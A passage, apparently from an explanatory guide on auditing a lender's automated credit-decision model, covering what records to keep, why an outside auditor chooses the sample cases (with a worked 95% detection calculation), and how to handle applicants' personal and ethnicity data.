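| Reviewers' first answers, the model's scores and the final decisions | Count how often reviewers corrected or added mistakes |
| Alarms, complaints, model updates and the lender's response to each | Compare the dates with changes in decisions and the names of those responsible |

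The file also needs a list of failed tests and missing data. A buyer may not get everything from its vendor, but it can record what it asked for and what the vendor refused.

An outside auditor, not the company, should choose which cases to check. Suppose a lender can't reproduce 5% of its past decisions. If the auditor picks 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one that can't be reproduced is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. A perfect result on 60 decisions picked by the lender would show only that it can reproduce those 60.

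Applicants' personal data shouldn't go into a widely circulated file. The lender can give most readers the counts and let an auditor examine individual cases on the lender's systems. Where Article 4a requires the lender to delete ethnicity data, it should keep the group totals, the code that produced them and the deletion date. An auditor could then check the arithmetic, but would need a new sample to test the original classifications.
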